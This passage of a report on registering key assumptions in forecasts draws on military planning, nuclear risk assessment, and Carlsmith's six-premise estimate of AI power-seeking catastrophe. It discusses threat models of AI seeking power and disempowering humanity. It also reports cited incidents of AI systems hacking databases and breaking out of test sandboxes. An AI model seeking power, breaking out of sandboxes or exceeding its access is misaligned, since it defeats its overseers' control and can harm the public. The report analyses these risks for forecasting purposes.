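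In 2004 Cheikes and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts using this technique list several explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them, looking especially for evidence against an explanation. The technique is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. In the test, it reduced this bias only among participants without a professional background in intelligence.

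Neither study tested the key assumptions check, which examines the premises of one judgment rather than comparing rival explanations. Their results are still a reason not to assume that a sensible procedure must help. If the MITRE result carries over, a register may help newcomers more than it helps the experienced forecasters whose estimates attract the most attention.

### Staffs that did not replan

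A signpost is useful only if someone acts on it, and the evidence from military staffs is discouraging. Rydmark's *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control* describes a 2011 study by Brehmer and Thunholm in which staffs received information indicating that the assumptions behind their plans no longer held, but did not replan in time. Riese, Peters and Kirin found similar results in 2008.

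Rydmark suggests that the staffs may have lacked a good technique for assessing assumptions and so did not notice that theirs had failed. They may instead have noticed the information and explained it away. Cohen and colleagues open their report with a scenario of this kind. Two officers on a helicopter patrol can't see some of the bunkers marked on their map and decide that snow must be covering them. When the hills look wrong, they blame the shadows of the setting sun. Enough landmarks match for them to feel sure of their course, but they are lost over enemy territory.

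A staff that misses the news needs clearer signposts and someone assigned to watch them, while one that explains the news away needs a rule written in advance, like those Europe's armies wrote before 1914. In the toy timeline model, the rule might be to shorten the forecast from 24 months to 16 if the measured doubling time is 4 months.

Rydmark cites results from Brehmer and Thunholm indicating that staffs can replan in time if they use techniques to identify crucial assumptions and watch for early signs of failure. Rydmark calls the results limited and uncertain, and wants more systematic and controlled studies.

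Official planning guidance may be part of the problem. Marshall (2011), a retired brigadier general, points out in *The Joker Is Wild* that American joint doctrine tells staffs to try to resolve all their assumptions before they issue an order. Marshall worries that staffs will conclude they can stop managing assumptions once they have written the plan. The doctrine also requires assumptions to be valid but gives no method for checking that they are.

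Marshall proposes a matrix that the staff keeps using while the plan is under way. For each assumption, the staff rates how likely it is to be correct, how sensitive it is to changing conditions, how much damage its failure would do, how soon an answer is needed, and how much of the missing information has arrived. The matrix also links each assumption to a particular decision and, where necessary, a backup plan. In an evacuation, for example, planners may assume without noticing that civilians can reach the collection points. Once they write this down, they must decide whether troops will fetch people who can't. Marshall gives no data on whether staffs that use such a matrix replan sooner.

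In Rydmark's own proposal, the staff first asks what will and will not be the case according to the plan, covering seven subjects that include the enemy, the terrain and the time available. One answer might be that a certain bridge will be passable at 3 p.m. on Friday. The staff then works out what could make each assumption fail and what would follow, and rates the probability and the consequences.

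It also rates the strength of the knowledge behind those ratings, which a probability alone does not show. Two assumptions might each have an estimated 5 percent chance of failing, one based on decades of records and the other on a guess. Rydmark would have the staff treat the second as the greater risk. Rydmark had not yet tested the technique, but a rating for strength of knowledge would be a sensible field in an AI register, where many probabilities rest on judgment alone.

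### Testing a register on forecasts

None of these studies shows that plans succeed more often when planners list their assumptions. Cohen and colleagues measured written arguments, and the staff studies measured whether people replanned. Folker's experiments come closest because they measured accuracy, but they tested a different technique, and only one of the two found an improvement.

Forecasts are much easier to test than plans. The competing parallel plan that RAND wanted in 1993 is rarely affordable, but competing forecasts are easy to arrange because any number of people can forecast the same event without affecting it. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of forecasters to write a register, while the other half worked as usual for the same amount of time. Everyone would answer the same questions about AI progress over the next year.

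The researchers could then compare the groups' Brier scores. For a yes-or-no question, one common version of this score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The researchers could also record how quickly each group revised its forecasts after news that contradicted a common assumption, which would test whether forecasters act on their signposts.

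Such a trial could show within a year or two whether registers improve short-term forecasts of AI progress. Nobody can score estimates of catastrophe in time to learn from the result, so the trial could provide at most indirect evidence that registers improve those estimates.

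## Key assumptions in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers also make estimates they can't check against a long record of outcomes. If a reactor is expected to suffer core damage (serious damage to its fuel) three times in 100,000 years of operation, it will almost certainly close before anyone learns whether the figure was right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still bases decisions on such figures, so it asks plant operators which assumptions could change those decisions.

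### How engineers calculate a core damage frequency

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as losing power from the grid, and estimate how often each occurs. They then draw an event tree that branches according to whether each safety system works. For each system, a fault tree shows which combinations of equipment failures and human errors would disable it. Engineers estimate the probability of each failure, multiply the probabilities along every path that leads to core damage, and add the results.

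Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power 3,000 times in 100,000 years, or about once every 33 years. Both backup diesel generators fail in 0.2 percent of those cases, which leaves the plant on batteries 6 times. In 10 percent of those blackouts, nobody restores power before the batteries run out, and the core is damaged, so this path contributes 0.6 core damage events per 100,000 years. If all the other paths contribute 2.4, the core damage frequency is 3.0 per 100,000 years.

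Multiplying two probabilities can give the wrong answer when both rest on the same evidence. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that fails only if two similar valves both fail to open. Each valve has an average failure probability of 0.0015, and squaring it gives about 2.3 in a million. But the engineers are unsure of the true failure rate, and if one valve is worse than they thought, so is the other. The correct average is 6.0 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. If X is the uncertain failure probability, E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X), so squaring the average leaves out the variance. An AI risk estimate made by multiplying several probabilities can be too low for the same reason, if the forecaster could be wrong about all of them at once.

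### What makes an assumption "key"

NUREG-1855, Revision 1, an NRC report by Drouin and colleagues, describes an assumption as a decision or judgment about which data, approach or model to use. An assumption indicates a "source of model uncertainty" if experts have no consensus on the choice and a different choice is known to affect the model and its results. For example, battery life depends on how quickly operators switch off nonessential equipment, and an analyst with no data on this has to assume a time.

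A source of uncertainty, or the assumption related to it, is "key" if it could affect the results used in a decision and so might influence that decision. In practice, analysts ask whether a reasonable alternative assumption would bring the risk close to or past the acceptance guideline, the limit that applies to the decision. An assumption can therefore be key to one request from a plant and irrelevant to the next. This closely matches the decision-related part of the definition of "load-bearing", except that the nuclear analyst starts with a limit that somebody else has set.

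Analysts can find the assumptions by checking whether meeting each requirement in the industry's PRA standard involved one. They then set aside any that aren't relevant to the plant's request. If the plant wants to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer, for instance, analysts may need to examine only the accidents that begin with a loss of grid power.

Analysts record whether each assumption is conservative, meaning that it makes the risk look higher than a realistic one would. Conservative assumptions can hide other problems. If analysts assume that the batteries last only two hours, blackouts may account for most of the estimated risk, and a real weakness in the pumps will look minor by comparison.

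Analysts don't have to test alternatives to a "consensus model". Such a model has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used, and the NRC has used or accepted it for the same kind of request. This saves a lot of work, but an assumption every expert shares then never counts as a source of model uncertainty, even if it is wrong. ABP is better suited to finding such assumptions. The NRC partly addresses the problem by requiring layered defenses, safety margins and monitoring as well as an acceptable calculation, because no calculation can include a failure that nobody has thought of. AI forecasters should rarely exempt a model in their register from comparison with alternatives, since they agree on so little about how to model AI progress.

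### Testing an assumption about batteries

Drouin and colleagues illustrate the test with a core damage frequency of 3.0 per 100,000 years and a maximum acceptable frequency of 5.0. Suppose these figures apply to the plant above, which has asked the NRC for permission to do more maintenance while the reactor is running. The 10 percent chance of failing to restore power in time is based on the assumption that operators quickly switch off nonessential equipment to make the batteries last longer.

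Analysts can first test the extreme case in which nobody ever restores power in time. All 6 blackouts then lead to core damage, and the total rises from 3.0 to 8.4. The ratio between the two totals, 2.8, is called the risk achievement worth. The limit of 5.0 allows a ratio of only 1.7 (5.0 divided by 3.0), so the analysts can't dismiss the assumption. If the total had stayed below 5.0 even in this case, no alternative value could have changed the decision, and they could have stopped there.

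The analysts next work out how high p, the chance that nobody restores power in time, must be for the total to reach the limit of 5.0. The other paths contribute 2.4, so the total is 2.4 + 6p, which reaches 5.0 when p is about 43 percent. The analysts must then decide whether any credible alternative gives a probability that high. Drouin and colleagues call an alternative "credible" if it has a sound technical basis. Analysts often multiply an input by 2, 5 or 10, but the result means little unless they can justify the factor.

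Drouin and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, halving the battery life in case operators under stress don't complete every task. Suppose this raises the probability to 50 percent. The total becomes 5.4, which is over the limit, so the assumption is key.

| Assumption | Both generators fail | Power not restored in time | Core damage events per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.2% | 10% | 3.0 |
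| Nobody ever restores power in time | 0.2% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Batteries last half as long | 0.2% | 50% | 5.4 |
| Batteries last somewhat less long | 0.2% | 30% | 4.2 |
| Generators are less reliable | 0.3% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Both of the previous two changes | 0.3% | 30% | 5.1 |

The last three rows show why analysts can't always test assumptions one at a time. Somewhat shorter battery life adds 1.2 to the total and less reliable generators add 0.3, and neither change alone brings the total to the limit. Together they add 2.1, because the two probabilities multiply, and the total passes the limit. Drouin and colleagues therefore have analysts group assumptions that affect the same accidents and test each group together. Dewar's planners examined a combination only if someone made a case for it, but the structure of a numerical model usually shows which combinations matter.

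Other assumptions concern the structure of the model. If experts disagree about whether a system needs one pump or two, no single probability captures the disagreement. Analysts have to redraw the fault tree and rerun the calculation. This can take a lot of work, so they may first check whether the affected accidents are too rare to matter under either version.

### When an assumption takes the risk past the limit

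The plant's operator can still pursue its request after a result of 5.4. Drouin and colleagues give it three options, which it can combine. It can narrow the request so that it no longer affects blackouts. It can improve the model, perhaps by timing staff as they switch off equipment in a drill. Or it can add a monitoring program or a safeguard, such as a portable generator kept on site during maintenance. If the NRC's reviewers still find the justification insufficient, they may reject the request.

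The NRC's scrutiny also depends on how close the main estimate is to the limit. If the estimate is at least ten times lower, a short argument that the uncertainties don't matter is generally enough. If it is around the limit, reviewers expect extra safeguards and will probably audit the model. If it is clearly over the limit, they typically refuse the change unless it makes the plant safer overall. Dividing effort this way would also be sensible in an AI register, where a forecast that is years away from changing anyone's decision needs less checking than one that is a few months away.

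Monitoring is the part of this process that most resembles a signpost. Sometimes a plant's operator wants to relax the special requirements for certain equipment, but no accepted model predicts how much less reliable the equipment will become. Analysts then assume that its failure rate will rise by some factor and show that the added risk would be small. After approval, the operator has to keep checking that the actual increase stays below that factor. The assumption therefore has a threshold that would show it has failed and an operator who must watch for it. The military staffs who did not replan may have lacked both.

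Analysts have to make more assumptions about reactors that nobody has built yet. They can't walk through the plant to check that backup equipment is in separate rooms, or interview the people who run it, so they rely on drawings and data from other plants. Drouin and colleagues tell applicants to document these assumptions and to expect the regulator to hold them to those assumptions as the design progresses. Applicants should also check each assumption once the information becomes available. Most AI forecasts concern systems that don't exist yet, so their registers will consist largely of assumptions like these. Forecasters should record when someone will be able to check each one.

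The lists also save the regulator time. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) explains that outside experts first review a plant's basic model against the industry standard. The NRC's staff can then concentrate on the key assumptions and any concerns the experts raised, without examining the whole model in depth. American regulations require some newer plants to upgrade their PRAs every four years, an interval that would be far too long for AI forecasts.

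### Assumption deviation risk

The battery test shows what would happen if the assumption were wrong, but not how likely that is. Another assumption could produce the same 5.4 and be much less likely to fail. In 2013 the risk researcher Terje Aven proposed assessing "assumption deviation risk" to fill this gap. The assessor considers how far reality could depart from an assumption, how likely each departure is, how it would change the result, and how strong the knowledge behind those judgments is. In *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments* (2017), Khorsandi and Aven present this as an addition to sensitivity analysis and acknowledge that it remains difficult to put into practice.

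Berner and Flage (2016), in *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, justify the extra work of examining assumptions by pointing out that two identical numbers may have very different foundations. They sort uncertain assumptions into six classes and recommend a way of handling each.

*An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, by Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, turns the idea into a scoring procedure and applies it to flooding at a nuclear plant. Experts estimate how likely an assumption is to be wrong and by what percentage. Analysts then calculate the margin, which is how far the assumed value could move before the decision changes. In the battery example, the assumed probability is 10 percent. If experts believe the true figure is 30 percent, the deviation is +200 percent. The decision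 would change at about 43 percent, a margin of roughly +330 percent, so the error the experts expect is too small to change it.

The experts also rate their knowledge from 1 to 3 on five criteria: how realistic the assumptions are, how well the experts understand the phenomenon, whether they have reliable data, whether their peers agree, and how expert they are themselves. A weighted average gives the overall strength of knowledge. The procedure combines all this into one of three levels of criticality. An assumption is very critical if the knowledge behind it is weak and its failure might take the risk past the safety limit. Analysts can rely on an assumption at the middle level only if no other assumption is critical, which gives some protection against several moderate errors occurring together.

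This method would help readers of an AI forecast because it separates assumptions that are probably wrong but harmless from those that are probably right but would be disastrous if they failed. However, its lowest likelihood category runs from 0 to 20 percent, so an assumption with a 19 percent chance of failing scores the same as one with a 1 percent chance, and that difference matters a great deal when the outcome is a catastrophe. A more serious weakness is that Bani-Mustafa and colleagues consider only assumptions that change a number in the model, not those about the model's structure. In the toy timeline model, they could rate the 160-hour target but not the assumption that every doubling takes equally long.

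### Pedigree scoring

Pedigree scoring can cover structural assumptions because it rates where an assumption came from and does not require a percentage error. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced it as part of a system for describing the quality of numbers used in policy. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues later applied it to environmental models, and in 2011 Penny Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Arthur Petersen adapted it to the assumptions in such models.

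A group of reviewers scores each assumption against several criteria. They ask how plausible it is, how many other choices the modeler could have made, and whether other experts would have made the same choice. They also ask whether a shortage of time, money or data forced the choice, and whether the modeler's own views or interests could have influenced it. Reviewers then compare these scores, called the assumption's pedigree, with its influence on the result. Assumptions with a large influence and a poor pedigree need the most attention.

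Suppose reviewers scored the toy timeline model. The 6-month doubling time might score fairly well, because it comes from measurements and other modelers would probably choose something similar. The 160-hour target would score badly, because a modeler could easily have chosen 40 hours or 2,000, and experts would disagree about which was right. The low pedigree score would show that the modeler had little basis for choosing the target, which a sensitivity run can't show because it only measures how much the target matters. The assumption of equal doublings might also score poorly, even though nobody can say by what percentage it is wrong.

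The scores don't establish whether an assumption is correct, because a low-scoring guess can be right and experts who agree on a high-scoring assumption may share an error. The individual scores are more informative than their average, which can hide that an assumption is plausible but convenient for its author. An AI register could include a short pedigree note with each entry and use the deviation method only for numerical assumptions.

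### What AI risk assessment lacks

Nuclear analysts have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They broadly agree on the structure of the model, with its event trees and fault trees, and they have a regulator that sets limits. But serious failures are rare, so data are often scarce, and Drouin and colleagues list digital control systems among the equipment whose failure modes experts don't fully understand. Even so, an analyst who changes one assumption can usually keep the rest of the model and compare the new result with an agreed limit.

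Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the first two of these advantages don't carry over to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into parts, measure how often each part fails and combine the results, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and its behavior can change after further training. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A fault tree drawn before release could therefore omit the most important path to failure.

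They nonetheless think developers should estimate risks numerically, using broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Assessors start from features of the AI system, including its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They combine this reasoning with test results and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook then summarizes the estimated risks, and decision-makers receive this summary with documents that explain the reasons.

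Recording assumptions is central to the proposal. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a whole assessment may become invalid if an assumption about a system's behavior or its safeguards proves false. They say current safety assessments often don't state or justify such assumptions, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust the conclusions. A written record would address this problem, but a complete one could contain hundreds of assumptions, and readers would still need to know which matter most.

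One way to choose is to count an assumption as load-bearing if a credible alternative would move the estimate into a different band. Suppose one band covers annual probabilities from 0.1 to 1 percent. An assumption that doubles the risk from 0.2 to 0.4 percent would not qualify, while one that doubles it from 0.8 to 1.6 percent would. The rule is easy to apply, but the boundary at 1 percent is arbitrary unless someone would act differently on either side of it. In nuclear regulation, the NRC sets a boundary that has consequences. No regulator has set a comparable limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so whoever relies on the estimate has to say what probability would change their decision.

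## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) puts the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises, published a probability for each, and multiplied them. This made far more of his assumptions explicit than most estimates do. Nuclear engineers also multiply the probabilities of successive steps, but Carlsmith had no failure records to draw on, and he calls his numbers subjective and unstable.

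### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems, called "advanced AI" below, that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any objective, a system with faulty objectives may seek power in ways nobody intended.

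Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns are calculated from Carlsmith's numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Estimate if this premise were certain | Estimate if this and all earlier premises proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building advanced AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
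| Alignment difficulty: a system that won't seek power is much harder to build than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% | 24.7% |
| High-impact failures: systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 38% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% | 95% |
| Catastrophe: the loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.4% | 100% |

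The product of the six probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to above 10 percent. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed, and it gives only a lower bound for the overall estimate. A commenter in an online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that readers shown only a lower bound anchor on the lowest number in a forecaster's range.

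### Which premise is load-bearing

A sensitivity test that changed each premise in turn by the same percentage would rank all six equally, because raising any factor in a product by a tenth raises the result by a tenth. But the premises differ in how far they can rise, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Raising a premise from 40 to 100 percent would multiply the result by 2.5, while raising one from 65 percent to 100 would multiply it by about 1.5, and one from 95 percent by about 1.05.

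Suppose a reader's decision would change if the estimate passed 10 percent. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment are the only premises that could raise it past 10 percent if either one were certain. If both were certain, the estimate would be 32 percent. If timelines and incentives were both certain instead, it would be 9.9 percent.

All six premises are load-bearing for a lower estimate, because if any one fails, the probability of this particular path falls to zero. Even the catastrophe premise, which can hardly rise above its current 95 percent, would cut the estimate to about 2 percent if it were lowered to 40 percent. A register for this estimate should therefore record the effect of both raising and lowering each premise's probability, since a reader who fears underestimating the risk needs to watch different premises from one looking for reassurance.

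### Assumptions taken as given

Carlsmith gives each premise some chance of being false. The calculation also depends on assumptions that have no such number.

The estimate assumes that its six premises cover the main routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith names exceptions, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for them. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that defining the risk narrowly lowers the estimate and may give readers a false sense of security.

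The calculation also assumes that Carlsmith judged each probability as if the earlier premises were true, but the later revision suggests otherwise. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith explains that a 5 percent risk and a 65 percent chance of advanced AI imply about a 92 percent chance of being safe once such systems exist. Carlsmith did not expect to feel that safe when facing machines that surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith made the correction by checking whether the published numbers were consistent with each other, which any reader could have done in 2021.

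Conditional judgments are especially difficult when one unknown fact affects several premises, as when one uncertain failure rate applied to both valves in the nuclear example. In an invented example, a forecaster gives two premises 40 percent each because the right figure for each is equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent. The average product is 16 percent if the two uncertainties are unrelated, but 25 percent if government competence determines both. In a related point about another layered model of AI risk, Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the relationships between the model's layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

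The choice of average is also an assumption. In the unrelated case, the four equally likely products are 1, 7, 7 and 49 percent, so the median is 7 percent and the mean is 16 percent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that the mean is misleading when the inputs are this uncertain, and finds it more likely than not that the risk is below 3 percent. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention usually needs the mean, because the money would matter most in the unlikely high-risk cases.

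The last of these assumptions is the 2070 horizon. Carlsmith chose it because many readers could expect to live to see the claims tested, and notes that a later date would raise the numbers. The date also affects other premises. Carlsmith's 40 percent for alignment difficulty partly reflects that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If advanced AI arrived in 2030, a reader who changed only the timelines premise, to 100 percent, would get an overall estimate of 7.9 percent, but would overlook that researchers had lost most of those 50 years.

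### The many-stages objection

Some critics think that splitting a claim into stages makes the estimated probability too low. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each about a 50 percent chance, and arrived at 2 percent overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74 percent.

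Yudkowsky attributes such failures to three errors. People don't fully imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had come true, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. But one famous miss doesn't show how often such failures happen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, used the method all the time.

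In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's estimate. If a forecaster tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each of n stages about 50 percent, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three stages and 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is between these two, and Soares suspects that much of that figure comes from the format. Soares's own estimate shows a milder effect, falling from 77 percent with three premises to 69 percent with six.

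As a remedy, Soares suggests that forecasters also list what must go right for humanity to survive. The list might include at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Assigning these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Someone who finds both lists plausible then has to reconcile a 5 percent chance of catastrophe with a chance of more than 77 percent.

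Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and agrees that the bias is possible, but replies that some outcomes do require several things to happen, and that combining them into one premise hides this. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, where separate estimates are clearly appropriate. Carlsmith also doubts that humanity needs everything on the survival list, since it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

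Carlsmith tried a version with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also gives about 5 percent. This is weak evidence against the bias, because he was already used to the six-premise version and deliberately kept the numbers consistent. A better check would be to estimate the probability of the conclusion directly before assigning probabilities to the premises, and to publish both estimates.

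*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains how the opposite format, a list of alternative routes to an outcome, can inflate the outcome's probability. Ten independent routes at 5 percent each give about a 40 percent chance that at least one occurs. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a software model based on Carlsmith's premises. People who discussed the model thought its structure leaned toward optimism, but they did not want simply to replace it with one that leaned toward pessimism.

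The many-stages objection is a good reason to distrust the exact 5 percent figure, but it doesn't show what the figure should be. Carlsmith's most useful suggestion for a register is to turn any underlying cause that links several premises into a premise of its own. General competence in responding to AI risk would be one candidate.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers allowed it to publish their comments. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough subjective probabilities because it considered even these better than words such as "plausible". Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put similar questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Carlsmith reports their May 2023 results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking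 AI an existential risk?”*.

The table shows estimates from five of the twelve reviewers, with those of Carlsmith and the superforecasters for comparison. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the overall probability each person or group gave.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
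| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

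Soares gave the highest overall figure, more than 77 percent, over three million times Thorstad's. Modest disagreements on individual premises can also produce a large gap. Lifland's estimate is six times Carlsmith's, although Lifland agreed about timelines and never gave a premise more than twice Carlsmith's probability. Kokotajlo, who was among the reviewers worried about the many-stages bias, gave an overall figure of 65 percent but six answers that multiply to only 44 percent.

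The reviewers differed especially widely on disempowerment, with answers from below 1 percent to 95 percent. Much of the disagreement was about "warning shots", early failures serious enough to provoke a response but not catastrophic. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct such failures fairly easily unless AI advanced very suddenly or many systems deceived them at once. Kokotajlo saw many ways the world might get no suitable warning, and doubted it would respond well if it got one.

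The software engineer was also optimistic about warning shots but applied that optimism to a different premise, giving high-impact failures only 10 percent and disempowerment 90 percent. This reviewer and Aschenbrenner largely shared a belief about how society reacts to early failures, but someone comparing their columns would think they disagreed about disempowerment. A register would show this agreement only if it listed that belief as a separate assumption.

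The result also depends on how the answers are combined. The median of the twelve overall estimates is below 3 percent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which works from the reviewers' answers to the individual premises, gives a median of 9.15 percent. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers gives 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall median. A published "expert median" should therefore come with a note on how it was calculated.

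The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Carlsmith lowered the overall estimate somewhat in response but found few of their arguments persuasive, and considers the catastrophe premise largely a question of ethics. Superforecasters' record on shorter-term questions may also be a poor guide here, since they gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard it achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

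### Premises that already have a probability

Carlsmith gave a 65 percent probability that advanced AI will be feasible by 2070, so his 5 percent estimate of catastrophe already includes a 35 percent chance that it won't be. Registering a premise with a probability may therefore seem pointless, because Dewar's planners were looking for assumptions whose failure their plan didn't allow for.

However, although the estimate allows for the premise being false, it should be revised once someone finds out whether the premise is true. If advanced AI proves feasible, the estimate should rise to 7.9 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate should fall to zero. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.65 × 7.9 + 0.35 × 0 = 5.1 percent, so neither outcome would show that the original estimate was wrong. The register entry records the planned revision.

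In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith shows that forecasters can expect their estimates to move in a particular direction without being inconsistent. Here, a 65 percent chance of an increase is balanced by a smaller chance of a larger fall. A consistent forecaster's estimate has at most a 50 percent chance of ever doubling and at most a 10 percent chance of ever rising tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent but thinks the next impressive AI system will probably persuade them that it is 5 percent should raise their estimate now.

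The objection doesn't apply to assumptions taken as given, because the estimate assigns them no chance of failing. A 2026 forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, shows how much they can matter. In 2025 the individual forecaster who wrote it had multiplied probabilities for 11 claims to get 37.5 percent, then reduced this to 3.38 percent with several discounts, mostly for other people's apparent lack of alarm. A year later, new evidence about the claims raised the first figure only to 42.2 percent. With the old discounts, the final estimate would have been about 4 percent.

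The forecaster's estimate rose to 17.42 percent mainly because the forecaster dropped most of the discounts and instead gave 60 percent of the weight to superforecasters, whose median was 0.88 percent. The forecaster calls that weight largely arbitrary and says it was 80 percent the previous year. With an 80 percent weight, the new estimate would have been about 9 percent. A register that covered only the 11 claims would have missed most of the change.

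### Premises affected by events up to late 2026

Carlsmith warns that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, so it is hard to say when an event has settled one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) links the premises to more specific claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Methods for choosing signposts can build on such claims, but recent events already bear on several of Carlsmith's own premises.

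The premises on timelines and incentives have the clearest support. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* points to AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science, and to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks and have become much better and more widely useful. The breakthroughs make Carlsmith's 65 percent for timelines look too low, and the spread of agents suggests that developers have strong incentives to build systems that plan. Treating both premises as true would nearly double the estimate, to 9.9 percent, before adjusting for the shorter time left to solve the technical problem.

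The premise that alignment is difficult has also become more plausible. The post cites AI systems that hacked into other organizations' databases, and admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic that they can't prevent their models from breaking out of sandboxes, the isolated environments used for testing. This evidence shows that developers struggle to control systems they still want to build, but it doesn't settle the premise, which compares how hard it is to make a safe system with how hard it is to make an unsafe one that looks attractive.

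The same incidents are mixed evidence about high-impact failures. They caused far less than $1 trillion of damage, but they may serve as warnings that prompt people to prevent worse. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help pace the development of advanced AI. The forecaster became more optimistic on this point because of such responses. The US government's temporary restrictions on two Anthropic models in June are weaker evidence, because officials feared that foreign adversaries would misuse the models, not that the models would seek power.

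Effects like these can cancel out. Suppose a reader raises alignment difficulty from 40 to 60 percent because of the incidents and lowers high-impact failures from 65 to 45 percent because of the response. The overall estimate moves from 5.1 to 5.3 percent, and someone who saw just the total would conclude that little had happened. The register would show both large changes, the second of which could reverse if governments and companies lost interest.

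A higher probability for the disempowerment premise could raise the overall estimate a great deal, but no event so far has tested that premise directly. Forecasters must rely on evidence of how well people contain smaller failures, which becomes less relevant as AI systems grow more capable. The catastrophe premise is even harder to monitor because it depends largely on what makes a future valuable, which a forecaster is unlikely to learn from the news.

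## Choosing signposts by how far they would move AI risk forecasts

Planners who use ABP choose signposts by discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a numerical test instead. In two studies, it asked people with very different views of AI risk which near-term events would change their long-run estimates, and by how much. It wrote questions much narrower than Carlsmith's premises so that events could clearly settle them.

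### Calculating an expected shift

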